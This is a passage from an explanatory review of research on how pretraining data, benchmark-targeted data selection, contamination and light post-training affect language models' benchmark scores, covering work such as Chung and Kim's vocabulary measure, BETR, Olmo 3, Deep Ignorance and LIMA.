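For the FineWeb-Edu model with 1.34 billion parameters, UCE falls by 0.39 bits and the score rises by 2.73 points, or 7 points per bit. The fitted slope of 8 points per bit would give a gain of 3.1 points. Part of the difference arises because the slope was fitted to UCE values estimated from samples of the text, which fall by only 0.36 bits. With that figure, the slope gives 2.9 points, close to the actual gain. Both runs in this example are among the five used to fit the slope, so the close match does not count as a successful prediction.

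The larger models are a fairer test because they weren't used to fit the lines. The slopes predict gains of about 3.8 points on DCLM and 2.9 on FineWeb-Edu, and the actual gains were 3.3 and 1.8. So the larger models' scores also rose, but the number of points gained per bit depends on the model as well as the corpus.

The relationship is also nonlinear. On FineWeb-Edu, dropping only the worst-matching fifth of the documents produced about 2 of the 2.7 points gained. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing pages that are of little use for any test, such as lists or garbled text.

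Chung and Kim tested something close to this explanation by filtering for three other tests: LAMBADA, Social IQA and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores on the original seven tests were then about 1.7 points lower than those of models trained on random text. They should have been higher if filtering only removed useless pages, so the choice of target clearly matters. The choice mattered much less for scores on the three new tests. Filtering for those tests raised their average by 1.2 points on DCLM and 1.9 on FineWeb-Edu, while filtering for the original seven raised it by 1.0 and 1.3.

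The gains were mainly, but not only, in the targeted tests. The average for the four untargeted tests was flat, but one of them, LAMBADA, improved by 2.0 to 3.7 points in all four comparisons, almost as much as the targeted tests. CommonsenseQA, another of the four, could show little effect in either direction because its scores stayed near the 20% expected from guessing.

A large gain also doesn't require a low UCE. Chung and Kim tried BETR, an existing method that chooses documents whose meaning is similar to that of benchmark questions. With the smaller model on DCLM, it reduced UCE by only 0.09 bits but raised the targeted scores by 4.1 points, slightly more than their own filter did. At 14 points per bit, we would expect a gain of 1.3 points. The most likely reason is that models learn from a document's content, and word frequencies are an easily computed indicator of that content. For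 example, a page that often uses the words "friction" and "slope" may well explain why things slide.

### Whether leaked test questions explain the gains

If a corpus contained the test questions, both its vocabulary match and the scores would rise without the model having learned anything more general. Chung and Kim checked for this contamination by searching for 13-word sequences that appear in both a benchmark item and the training text. They compared 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks with samples of up to a million documents from each corpus. On nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match. Matches were more common on BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, especially in FineWeb-Edu, but they came from the passages that accompany questions, not from leaked answers.

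They then removed the matching items from the tests. For models trained on DCLM, removing 161 of the 36,934 targeted questions raised the larger model's advantage over random text from 3.11 to 3.16 points. For FineWeb-Edu, removing 163 items raised the advantage from 2.05 to 2.10.

In a more demanding check, they deleted every matching document from DCLM, about 0.13% of its 630 million, then repeated the filtering and retrained the smaller model. It still scored 3.40 points higher than the model trained on random text, compared with 4.13 before. This comparison uses one run of each kind, and the 0.73-point drop is within the usual variation between runs.

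Chung and Kim conclude that their checks rule out contamination as an explanation. The checks do rule out copying as the main cause, but a page that discusses a test question in different words may not share any 13-word sequence with it. Such a page would pass the check and could still help a model answer the question.

Another concern is that the target vocabulary included words from the test questions. Chung and Kim recalculated UCE using only the benchmarks' training questions. No value changed by more than 0.013 bits, so UCE doesn't depend on the exact questions used for scoring.

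### Where word frequencies stop predicting scores

UCE does not correctly rank the corpora by score on BLiMP, a test of English grammar in which a model has to assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. DCLM has the lowest UCE, but models trained on it score 61%, while those trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu score about 80%. This is unsurprising because grammar depends on word order, which UCE does not account for.

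Chung and Kim also count arithmetic and other languages as outside UCE's scope, but their experiments provide less evidence about these. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, the corpora have almost the same UCE and all the models score close to the 20% expected from guessing, so there was no difference in ability for UCE to predict. For other languages, they compared one model's scores on French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Arabic versions of PIQA, and found no consistent relation with UCE. But each version has its own vocabulary and entropy, so this is a comparison between different benchmarks, which UCE cannot be used for.

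The lack of evidence on mathematics is an important gap for the dispute about post-training. All the main experiments use base models with fewer than four billion parameters, and none of the ten tests requires a long chain of reasoning or a working program.

In a much larger experiment, Chung and Kim took a 30-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and supervised data, replacing only the web pages with a filtered selection. The model scored within 0.2 points of the ordinary version on MMLU-Pro, a harder form of MMLU, and they interpret this as matching it with fewer tokens. They ran the experiment once and did not test randomly selected pages, so the match may have nothing to do with vocabulary, and any smaller selection of decent web text might have done as well.

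The November revision also interprets the results more carefully, saying that UCE measures word distribution "and nothing above it". The February version concludes that benchmark performance often reflects "statistical alignment between training and evaluation data rather than abstract generalization". That doesn't follow from the experiments, because adding school science to the training data may bring its vocabulary closer to a science test's and also make the model better at answering new science questions.

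Even so, the experiments support the origin claim for the tests they cover. The corpora consist mostly of in-the-wild data, and training a model on a different selection of that data changes its scores in a fairly predictable direction.

### Data compared with architecture and size

Mayilvahanan and colleagues took a different approach to the same question. A model can get a poor test score because it hasn't learned its training text well or because that text wasn't much use for the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, separated these by plotting each model's loss on a test against its loss on ordinary text. The test loss is the loss on the correct answer, given the question. As a model trains, both losses usually fall, and the points trace a curve of this form:

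L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are constants the researchers fit to the points. If two ways of training produce models on the same curve, models that predict ordinary text equally well also do equally well on the test.

The researchers used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Some came from public models, and the rest came from models of around 400 million parameters they trained themselves. They varied the pretraining data, the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), the model's size, the length of text it could take in, and the settings of the training algorithm. Changing the data moved the models onto a clearly different curve. Changing the tokenizer or architecture moved them slightly, and the other changes made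 almost no difference.

The following results are for two of the models after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and Mamba works quite differently. "The Pile" here is a version of a well-known mixed corpus without its copyrighted parts.

| Pretraining data | Loss on ordinary text (Llama, Mamba) | Loss on test answers (Llama, Mamba) |
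|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58, 3.63 | 4.04, 3.88 |
| C4 | 3.58, 3.61 | 4.78, 4.75 |
| The Pile | 3.41, 3.41 | 4.68, 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 are equally good at predicting ordinary text, but their losses on the test answers differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the test loss by at most 0.16. Which dataset gives the lower loss depends on the test, as Chung and Kim also found. FineWeb-Edu gives lower losses on school science and MMLU, and C4 gives lower losses on HellaSwag and PIQA. This is useful confirmation because Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a different measure and trained their own models.

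A larger model usually reaches a lower loss on ordinary text, so it gets further down the curve and does better on the test, but its size doesn't change which curve it is on. A lower loss also doesn't always mean more correct answers. One Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, followed the curve closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that data matters more than architecture or size, but they studied only ordinary next-token training, so they did not compare data with post-training.

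### From counting words to removing text

Before these experiments, researchers mostly looked for the effects of pretraining data in finished models. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues linked models' accuracy on arithmetic questions to how often the terms in the questions appeared in the training text. Chung and Kim describe how others extended this analysis to rare people and things in factual questions, then to sequences of words, and in 2026 to how common a question's words are in general.

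Razeghi and colleagues did not change the training text, so they can't rule out that questions with rare terms are harder for other reasons. The trouble that 2022 models had with uncommon numbers is also a poor guide to current models, because developers have since begun using reinforcement learning with automatic checks on a large scale to improve mathematics. A model will probably still do worse on facts that its training text rarely mentions.

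A direct test is to train a model without the relevant text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did this for factual questions and reported a causal link between the amount of relevant text and accuracy. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, and filtered the data for both stages. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of specialist words, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the amount of training equal.

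They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The original test is a poor measure because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together, and scored the model by the probability it gave to each answer.

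On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored as well as the unfiltered model on general tests, including MMLU without its biology subjects. The origin claim predicts this kind of result. A model trained without the text on a subject does not learn that subject from the rest of its training.

O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. At first, circuit breaking lowered the scores about as much as filtering did. But after further training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects, the circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Those articles can't have taught the models this material, so the circuit-broken models must have kept it. The filtered models' scores also rose much less than the circuit-broken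 models' scores after training on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. So a model can score low after post-training and still have the knowledge, and knowledge left out of pretraining can be slow to add later, at least by training a model of this size on scientific papers.

The filtered models still did well on questions about the removed subject when given a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, which the models could learn from other text. The same filtering might therefore have much less effect on scores in a benchmark that lets models search the web.

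The researchers used another model to rewrite the biology papers with false information, then trained the filtered models on the result. They expected this to lower the scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the test. If so, exposure to a subject's language can raise a score even when the model learns nothing true about the subject, and some gains from better-matched vocabulary may not be gains in knowledge.

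### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of a much larger model to limit misuse. The removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

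Moonshot seems most likely to have filtered the post-training data, though this is uncertain. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the model a post-trained successor to Kimi K3 and infers from their similar size that both have the same base. The new model also had substantially more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If Maier is right, the new model's base was still trained on whatever material about cyberattacks was in K3's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed the material from the start of training.

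Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the difference between 33% and 90.5%. The other 48 points remained. One plausible reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skills. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to read the code, work out what goes wrong, write something that triggers the flaw, and fix its own mistakes. Ordinary debugging teaches most of these skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports major advances in coding for the same model. The filter may also have missed some relevant material, and K3's base may already have been able to do much of what the test requires, but not reliably.

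If the two models share a base, the score more than doubled with no change in the pretraining data. That would be hard to reconcile with the view that post-training adds little to what benchmarks measure, unless K3's base could already solve most of the same tasks given enough attempts.

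## How do benchmarks and training data shape each other?

A corpus can come to resemble a benchmark in two ways. Benchmark makers may draw on the kinds of writing found in the corpus, or corpus builders may choose text that raises benchmark scores. Wu and colleagues were referring to the first when they described benchmarks as structured samples of abilities found in natural text. If the second is also common, a model may have learned a tested ability in pretraining because someone added text that teaches it in order to raise the score.

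### Where test items come from

SWE-bench and MMLU both use material that people wrote for other people, not for models. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from problems reported on GitHub, each paired with the code change that solved it. A model gets the report and the code, and passes if its own change makes the project's tests succeed. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues had students gather nearly 16,000 questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing exams.

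Only part of HellaSwag is natural text. Each question consists of the start of a video caption or how-to article and four possible endings, one of which is correct. A person wrote the correct ending, but a language model wrote the wrong ones, and Zellers and colleagues kept those that other models were worst at rejecting. For GSM8K, OpenAI paid contractors to write about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and offered them machine-written questions as starting points. The problems are therefore not naturally occurring text, although word problems are an old and common genre.

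ZebraLogic is a benchmark designed from scratch. A program generates its 1,000 logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own. People have published such puzzles for decades, but mostly easier ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for text similar to ZebraLogic's puzzles. Apart from copies of the benchmark itself, most of what they found was far simpler.

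So the description fits the abilities these benchmarks test better than it fits the test items. All five test something that people do in writing, but only SWE-bench and MMLU consist mainly of text that people wrote for other purposes.

Even SWE-bench and HellaSwag are not representative samples. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Each change had to resolve a reported problem and come with tests that failed beforehand, so that a program could do the scoring. The benchmark therefore omits problems that nobody wrote a test for, and it covers no other programming languages. A model that solves 60% of SWE-bench may solve a much larger or smaller share of the problems that programmers report. HellaSwag instead overrepresents whatever confused language models in 2019.

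### Choosing pretraining text to match a benchmark

Most filters for pretraining text already aim at benchmarks indirectly, because developers try a filter, look at the scores and adjust it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes the aim explicit with benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), the method that Chung and Kim compared with their own vocabulary filter. It has three steps:

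1. A model turns more than 14,000 questions from ten benchmarks, and a sample of 10 million web documents, into vectors. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
2. Each question ranks all the sampled documents by closeness, and each document keeps the best rank that any question gave it. A page very close to one question therefore beats a page moderately close to many.
3. A simple word-based classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of the sample. The researchers run it on the whole pool of text and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

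The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets where these exist, so the method does not need the test questions. Targeting the test questions instead changed the average score by only 0.1 points.

They trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters. On one pool of web text, BETR needed 55% of the compute to match the average score of DCLM-Baseline, a leading filter, and 21% to match that of unfiltered text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 66.5% with BETR, 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline and 63.3% with no filter.

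The researchers also targeted one benchmark at a time. These are some of the scores for models of the same size trained on 140 billion tokens. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions.

| Benchmark targeted | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% | 15.6% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% | 25.3% |
| TriviaQA | 50.4% | 42.2% | 48.8% |
| All ten | 59.9% | 48.9% | 40.4% |

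The model trained on text chosen to target HellaSwag does barely better than guessing on MMLU. All four models learned from the same pool of web pages, which is good evidence that models can learn what these benchmarks test from natural text. The pages did not have to look much like the questions. Even the best-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any question, and a classifier could tell benchmark questions from web text 99.5% of the time.

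Choosing training text to target a few benchmarks can lower scores on others. The 7-billion-parameter model whose text targeted the original ten benchmarks averaged 44.2% on 39 others, compared with 46.3% for DCLM-Baseline. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. However, the 39 benchmarks come from the DCLM project's own test suite, which probably influenced the design of DCLM-Baseline. Each filter may therefore have done best on the tests its developers had used.

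### From a weak score to new training data

Developers can also use a model's mistakes to decide how to change its training data. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu describe one such procedure in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026). They label each test item by the information it supplies, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form of answer required. Items with the same labels make up a "capability slice", which is narrower than a benchmark but gives a steadier result than a single question. When a model does badly on a slice, the researchers identify the kind of text that would exercise the same operations, change the training data accordingly, and test the model again.

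They tried this on the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Their starting model solved two problems from 2025 and none from 2026, even though a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. They traced the weakness to particular combinations of operations, such as keeping track of constraints while counting cases, and selected synthetic exercises that used those combinations. After training on these exercises, the model solved eight problems from each year, and its general scores barely changed. Because the comparison is with the model before the extra training, it doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right exercises from the effect of training on more mathematics of any kind.

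The same procedure once revealed a fault in the training code rather than the data. During continued pretraining, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from about 47% to 25%. Li and colleagues noticed that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The training code had been skipping the marker that ends a text, so the model never learned when to stop. Fixing this raised the score to 66% on the same data. A benchmark score can therefore change a lot during pretraining for reasons unrelated to the training text or the model's reasoning.

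### Training on the test task

None of these methods requires training a model on the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such practices "training on the test task", meaning that developers use knowledge about a test's tasks when training a model. Their examples include adding instruction data to pretraining and choosing the pretraining mixture based on benchmark scores.

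Contamination differs from training on the test task because it involves particular test items. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on new questions of the same kind. Training on the test task can improve performance on new questions too, and developers usually do it deliberately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but they object that it makes comparisons unfair when one model has trained on the task and another has not.

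To measure the effect, they took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and separated those trained before November 2023 from those trained later. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the compute used to pretrain it and r is the accuracy of guessing. The constant c marks the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they then rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

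They then trained every model on the same examples before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, and afterwards the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Models also moved in the rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (maximum 21) and 4.8 on MMLU (maximum 16).

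Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the same questions in two formats, which Wu and colleagues did not do. HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge normally use a "cloze" format, which scores each option separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their biology test. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. When the researchers put MMLU into the cloze format, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. Apparently, the newer models were better at answering questions in the multiple-choice format but did not know more than older models trained with the same compute.

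This also suggests a different explanation for emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, the older models scored close to chance until their pretraining used around 10²² arithmetic operations. After they had practised on 64,000 questions, accuracy began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one seventeenth of the compute. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%. The models had probably been gaining knowledge gradually, but handled the question format too poorly for that knowledge to show in their scores.

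The MMLU results suggest that models learn the knowledge in pretraining and that a little task training helps them use it on the test. GSM8K is harder to interpret because 600,000 mathematics examples can teach both mathematics and the test format. Equal scores after this training show that older models can catch up when given the same practice, but not that the newer models' advantage was superficial.

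### Soft contamination

A training example can also pose the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination if learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the item. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for the closest matches to each item, then had a language model judge a selection of the matches. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, the test of short programs, and for 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

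Standard filters miss nearly all of these duplicates. A 13-word overlap check, similar to the one Chung and Kim used, removes 6.1% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates.

The MBPP result is not very surprising. One of the problems is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time, so Wu and colleagues would expect to find it in the training data. It is hard to distinguish what they describe as the natural source of an ability from what Spiesberger and colleagues describe as contamination. Whether this training data makes a score misleading depends on how people use the score. Familiar problems are appropriate for testing whether a model can write everyday Python, but a high MBPP score is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

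To see how much duplicates matter, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or reworded versions of half of a benchmark's items. The training answers included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a second, related benchmark. The table gives one type of rewording for each benchmark. MuSR has long stories, such as murder mysteries, that require several steps of reasoning.

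| Benchmark and starting score | Exact copies (trained half, other half) | Reworded (trained half, other half) | Related benchmark, before and after reworded training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | 87.9%, 87.3% | 85.8%, 86.2% | TrueDetective, 28.3% to 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | 48.4%, 43.4% | 39.2%, 36.2% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% to 49.3% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | 63.0%, 48.8% | 55.1%, 53.6% | HumanEval, 55.3% to 67.0% |

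After training on half of MuSR, the model improved as much on the other half as on the half it had trained on, so it had not simply memorised answers. Training on texts that were similar to the MuSR items but not duplicates barely changed its score. ZebraLogic is a poor test case because at least 49.5% of its test set already appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

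Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that gains extend to new items in the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. Their evidence about related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scores only slightly above chance on TrueDetective, so that test might not detect an improvement, and ARC-Challenge covers science, not logic puzzles. The only close match is HumanEval, which, like MBPP, consists of short Python programming tasks. The HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the MBPP score did. The margin of error is wide, but this result suggests that the model got better at writing short programs in general.

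The researchers also tried a more realistic amount of duplication. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, so they replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with reworded MuSR items, four for each of 125 questions. On the other 125 questions, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than when trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of this difference came from the model getting worse when trained on clean data. The rate is realistic only for common tasks like those in MBPP, since the search found no duplicates of MuSR.

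### Whether narrow data limits a model

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, make a stronger claim, that data aligned with benchmarks raises narrow scores while limiting a model's broader development. They trained four small models, with 0.6 billion parameters each, on about 1.2 trillion tokens:

- The baseline model trained on varied data.
- A second model used the same data but kept the learning rate high throughout.
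- For the first half of training, a third model saw a tenth of the data ten times in place of the full range.
- For the first half of training, a fourth model saw text that another model had rewritten in simpler words, with all code converted to JavaScript.

The experiment does not test the claim directly. Zou and colleagues did not train any of the four models on data chosen to resemble a benchmark, and they report no benchmark scores for them. Instead, they measured the share of weight matrices with a statistical property that earlier work associates with good training. At the end of training, this share was 78.6% for the baseline, 81.3% with repetition, 77.2% with rewriting and 61.2% with the high learning rate. They interpret the lower share with rewriting as lasting damage, but the difference of 1.4 percentage points from the baseline is only about three of the model's 224 matrices.

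Zou and colleagues also compared finished models that handle images. AndesVL scored 96% on reading documents but 27% on a test of visual mathematics, where two similar models scored above 50%. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The BETR experiments are better evidence that narrow data can produce a narrow model, because the researchers changed only the choice of training text.

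### How much training data is still in the wild

Olmo 3 is a useful case because its developers published both the data and how they chose it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the pretraining mix as "diverse, natural data". It has 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from GitHub code. People wrote most of this text for each other, but the developers used benchmarks to set the proportions. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a large set of benchmark questions, and calculated which mixture should do best on average.

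As a result, web pages about mathematics made up 0.4% of the available text but 2.6% of the mix, so the team used each page about four and a half times. Code rose from 1.5% to 6.9%. For ordinary web pages, the team also trained a quality filter whose examples of good text included collections of instructions and chats with AI models.

The team kept "task" data, such as question-and-answer pairs, out of pretraining, partly because it has "an outsized impact on evaluation results", which would have made other kinds of data hard to compare. In mid-training, they used a further 100 billion tokens, which combined the best pretraining text with a substantial amount of task data for mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions.

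Mid-training data for the previous model, OLMo 2, was further from natural text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the contents of the mathematics portion, about 99% of which is synthetic. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model wrote parts of this portion, which includes GSM8K's training questions. Including those questions is a very clear example of training on the test task, but it is not contamination, because they are separate from the questions used for scoring.

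Pretraining data also includes synthetic text. Nemotron-CC, one of the two pools used in the BETR experiments, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from web pages that a model has rephrased. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on why models are good at some tasks and bad at others, explains that when developers find a gap in performance, they can often generate data to fill it and keep only the examples that pass an automatic check. The essay warns that because developers find these gaps with benchmarks, a model may fit the type and format of benchmark data too closely.

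In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including reasoning data from the start of training. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. One model was trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the others, 20% of the tokens were questions with worked answers, much of this data written by other models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on high-quality reasoning examples and applied reinforcement learning to two of the models.

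These are the average scores for the model without reasoning data and for the one with the fullest mixture of it. The tests differ between stages, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Stage | Without reasoning data in pretraining | With it |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7% | 64.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 29.9% | 51.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 56.7% |

Doubling the fine-tuning of the model pretrained without reasoning data raised its average to 34.0%, still below 37.3%, the lowest average among the models pretrained with it. After reinforcement learning, the two models in the table scored 12.3% and 45.2% on the 2024 AIME.

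Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot fully make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, but their experiments support this only for the amounts they tried. The stronger model was pretrained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, and even the doubled fine-tuning probably contained much less than that. Post-training may also have harmed the weaker model. Its average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro fell from 47% after pretraining to 39% at the end, while the other model's rose from 54% to 65%. The researchers tested the models differently at the two stages, which may explain part of the fall, but some of the final gap may come from this harm rather than from the stronger model's better pretraining.

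Even so, the result suggests that post-training isn't the only way to add such abilities. It isn't evidence that they come from natural text, because developers had made the data to teach reasoning, in the question-and-answer format they also use for fine-tuning.

Scores depend on the data distribution, but if developers chose or wrote the text with a benchmark in mind, the benchmark also influenced that distribution. This may explain part of the correlation that Wu and colleagues found, because developers who select text this way would tend to produce models that both predict such text well and score well.

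### Whether targeted data can teach a real skill

Data designed for a test can still teach the skill that the test is meant to measure, just as students can learn algebra from a textbook written with an exam in mind. If it does, the model should also improve on problems that did not guide the choice of data.

The Olmo team prepared for this question by setting aside four benchmarks that they did not run on Olmo 3 until after its release. These are the results for the base models with 32 billion parameters:

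| Benchmark | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| LBPP (programming) | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| DeepMind Math | 22.0% | 29.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.6% | 77.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.9% | 49.7% |

On the benchmarks that guided development, the average score rose by 8 points for mathematics and 19 for code. The gains on the reserved tests were 7.6 and 13.6 points. The tests differ in difficulty, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the improvement evidently carried over to them. Many things changed between the two models, including the amount of training, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

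In BETR, a more controlled example, a model trained on text filtered to target the 39 other benchmarks averaged 65.0% on the original ten, compared with 63.3% for a model trained on unfiltered text. In smaller runs, adding targets beyond the first five steadily improved scores on untargeted benchmarks. Together with the HumanEval result, these gains are enough to reject the essay's claim that there are "no notable signs of generalization" beyond what models train on.

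However, most of the evidence is for transfer between similar tasks. The Olmo team chose each reserved benchmark to match a broad ability they were already targeting, and HumanEval and MBPP both test writing short Python functions. Gains on such tests show that a model has learned more than one benchmark's questions, but not how well it would do kinds of work that no benchmark had led its developers to include in training.

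## How much of a score can be drawn out of a model with little further training?

If a base model already has the abilities that a benchmark tests, a few examples or a better prompt should produce most of the score gain that post-training does. Researchers have tested this with smaller and smaller changes, from a thousand training examples in 2023 to two tokens in 2026.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". They reasoned that if post-training mostly teaches format, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

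"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and replies. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, so most of the post-training data was itself natural text. Crowd workers compared the model's replies to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated its reply as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

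These figures count ties in LIMA's favour. *MetaAI*, a critical forum post from the same year, separates out the ties and reports that LIMA won 18% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and lost 57%. The post also criticises the main evaluation for including no benchmarks. One commenter replied that human judgement may be more reliable, because benchmark questions leak and are often badly written. That is a fair defence of using human judgement to assess a chatbot's manner, but someone comparing two replies may not check whether the answers are right.

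LIMA's closest comparison was with Alpaca, which had the same base model and 52,000 fine-tuning examples. LIMA won 53% of the time and lost 26%. This is good evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. But because the two models shared a base model, the result can't show how much of their ability came from pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity did not track the quality of the model's replies during fine-tuning, so they chose among saved versions by hand. This adds to the doubts about comparing post-trained models by perplexity, which Wu and colleagues did.

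### Tests with right answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The LIMA-trained copy scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the other scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84% of the time and the other less than 1% of the time, which suggests that a preference test can fail to detect a threefold difference in accuracy.

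They also varied the number of training examples, and found that scores follow a power law:

P = a D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives 35.5% after 100 examples, 48.0% after 1,000 and 62.4% after 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by about 1.35. For programming, b is 23.43, so a tenfold increase multiplies the score by only 1.10.

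Both sides can cite this curve as evidence. The score keeps rising long after the first thousand examples, so a small set isn't enough to get the best result. But the first hundred examples produce more than half of the final score. The law can't hold indefinitely, since it would put the score above 100% at around 280,000 examples.

To find out what the extra examples teach, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style. But the later examples may only have made the models more reliable at reasoning they could already do some of the time, rather than teaching them a new ability.

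In another experiment, they did add new facts. They trained models on 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended, then asked questions that combined each event with another fact, such as who a chart-topping singer's father is. A model first trained on questions of this kind improved from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model at least a hundred facts that it can then use.

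### Changing only the last layer

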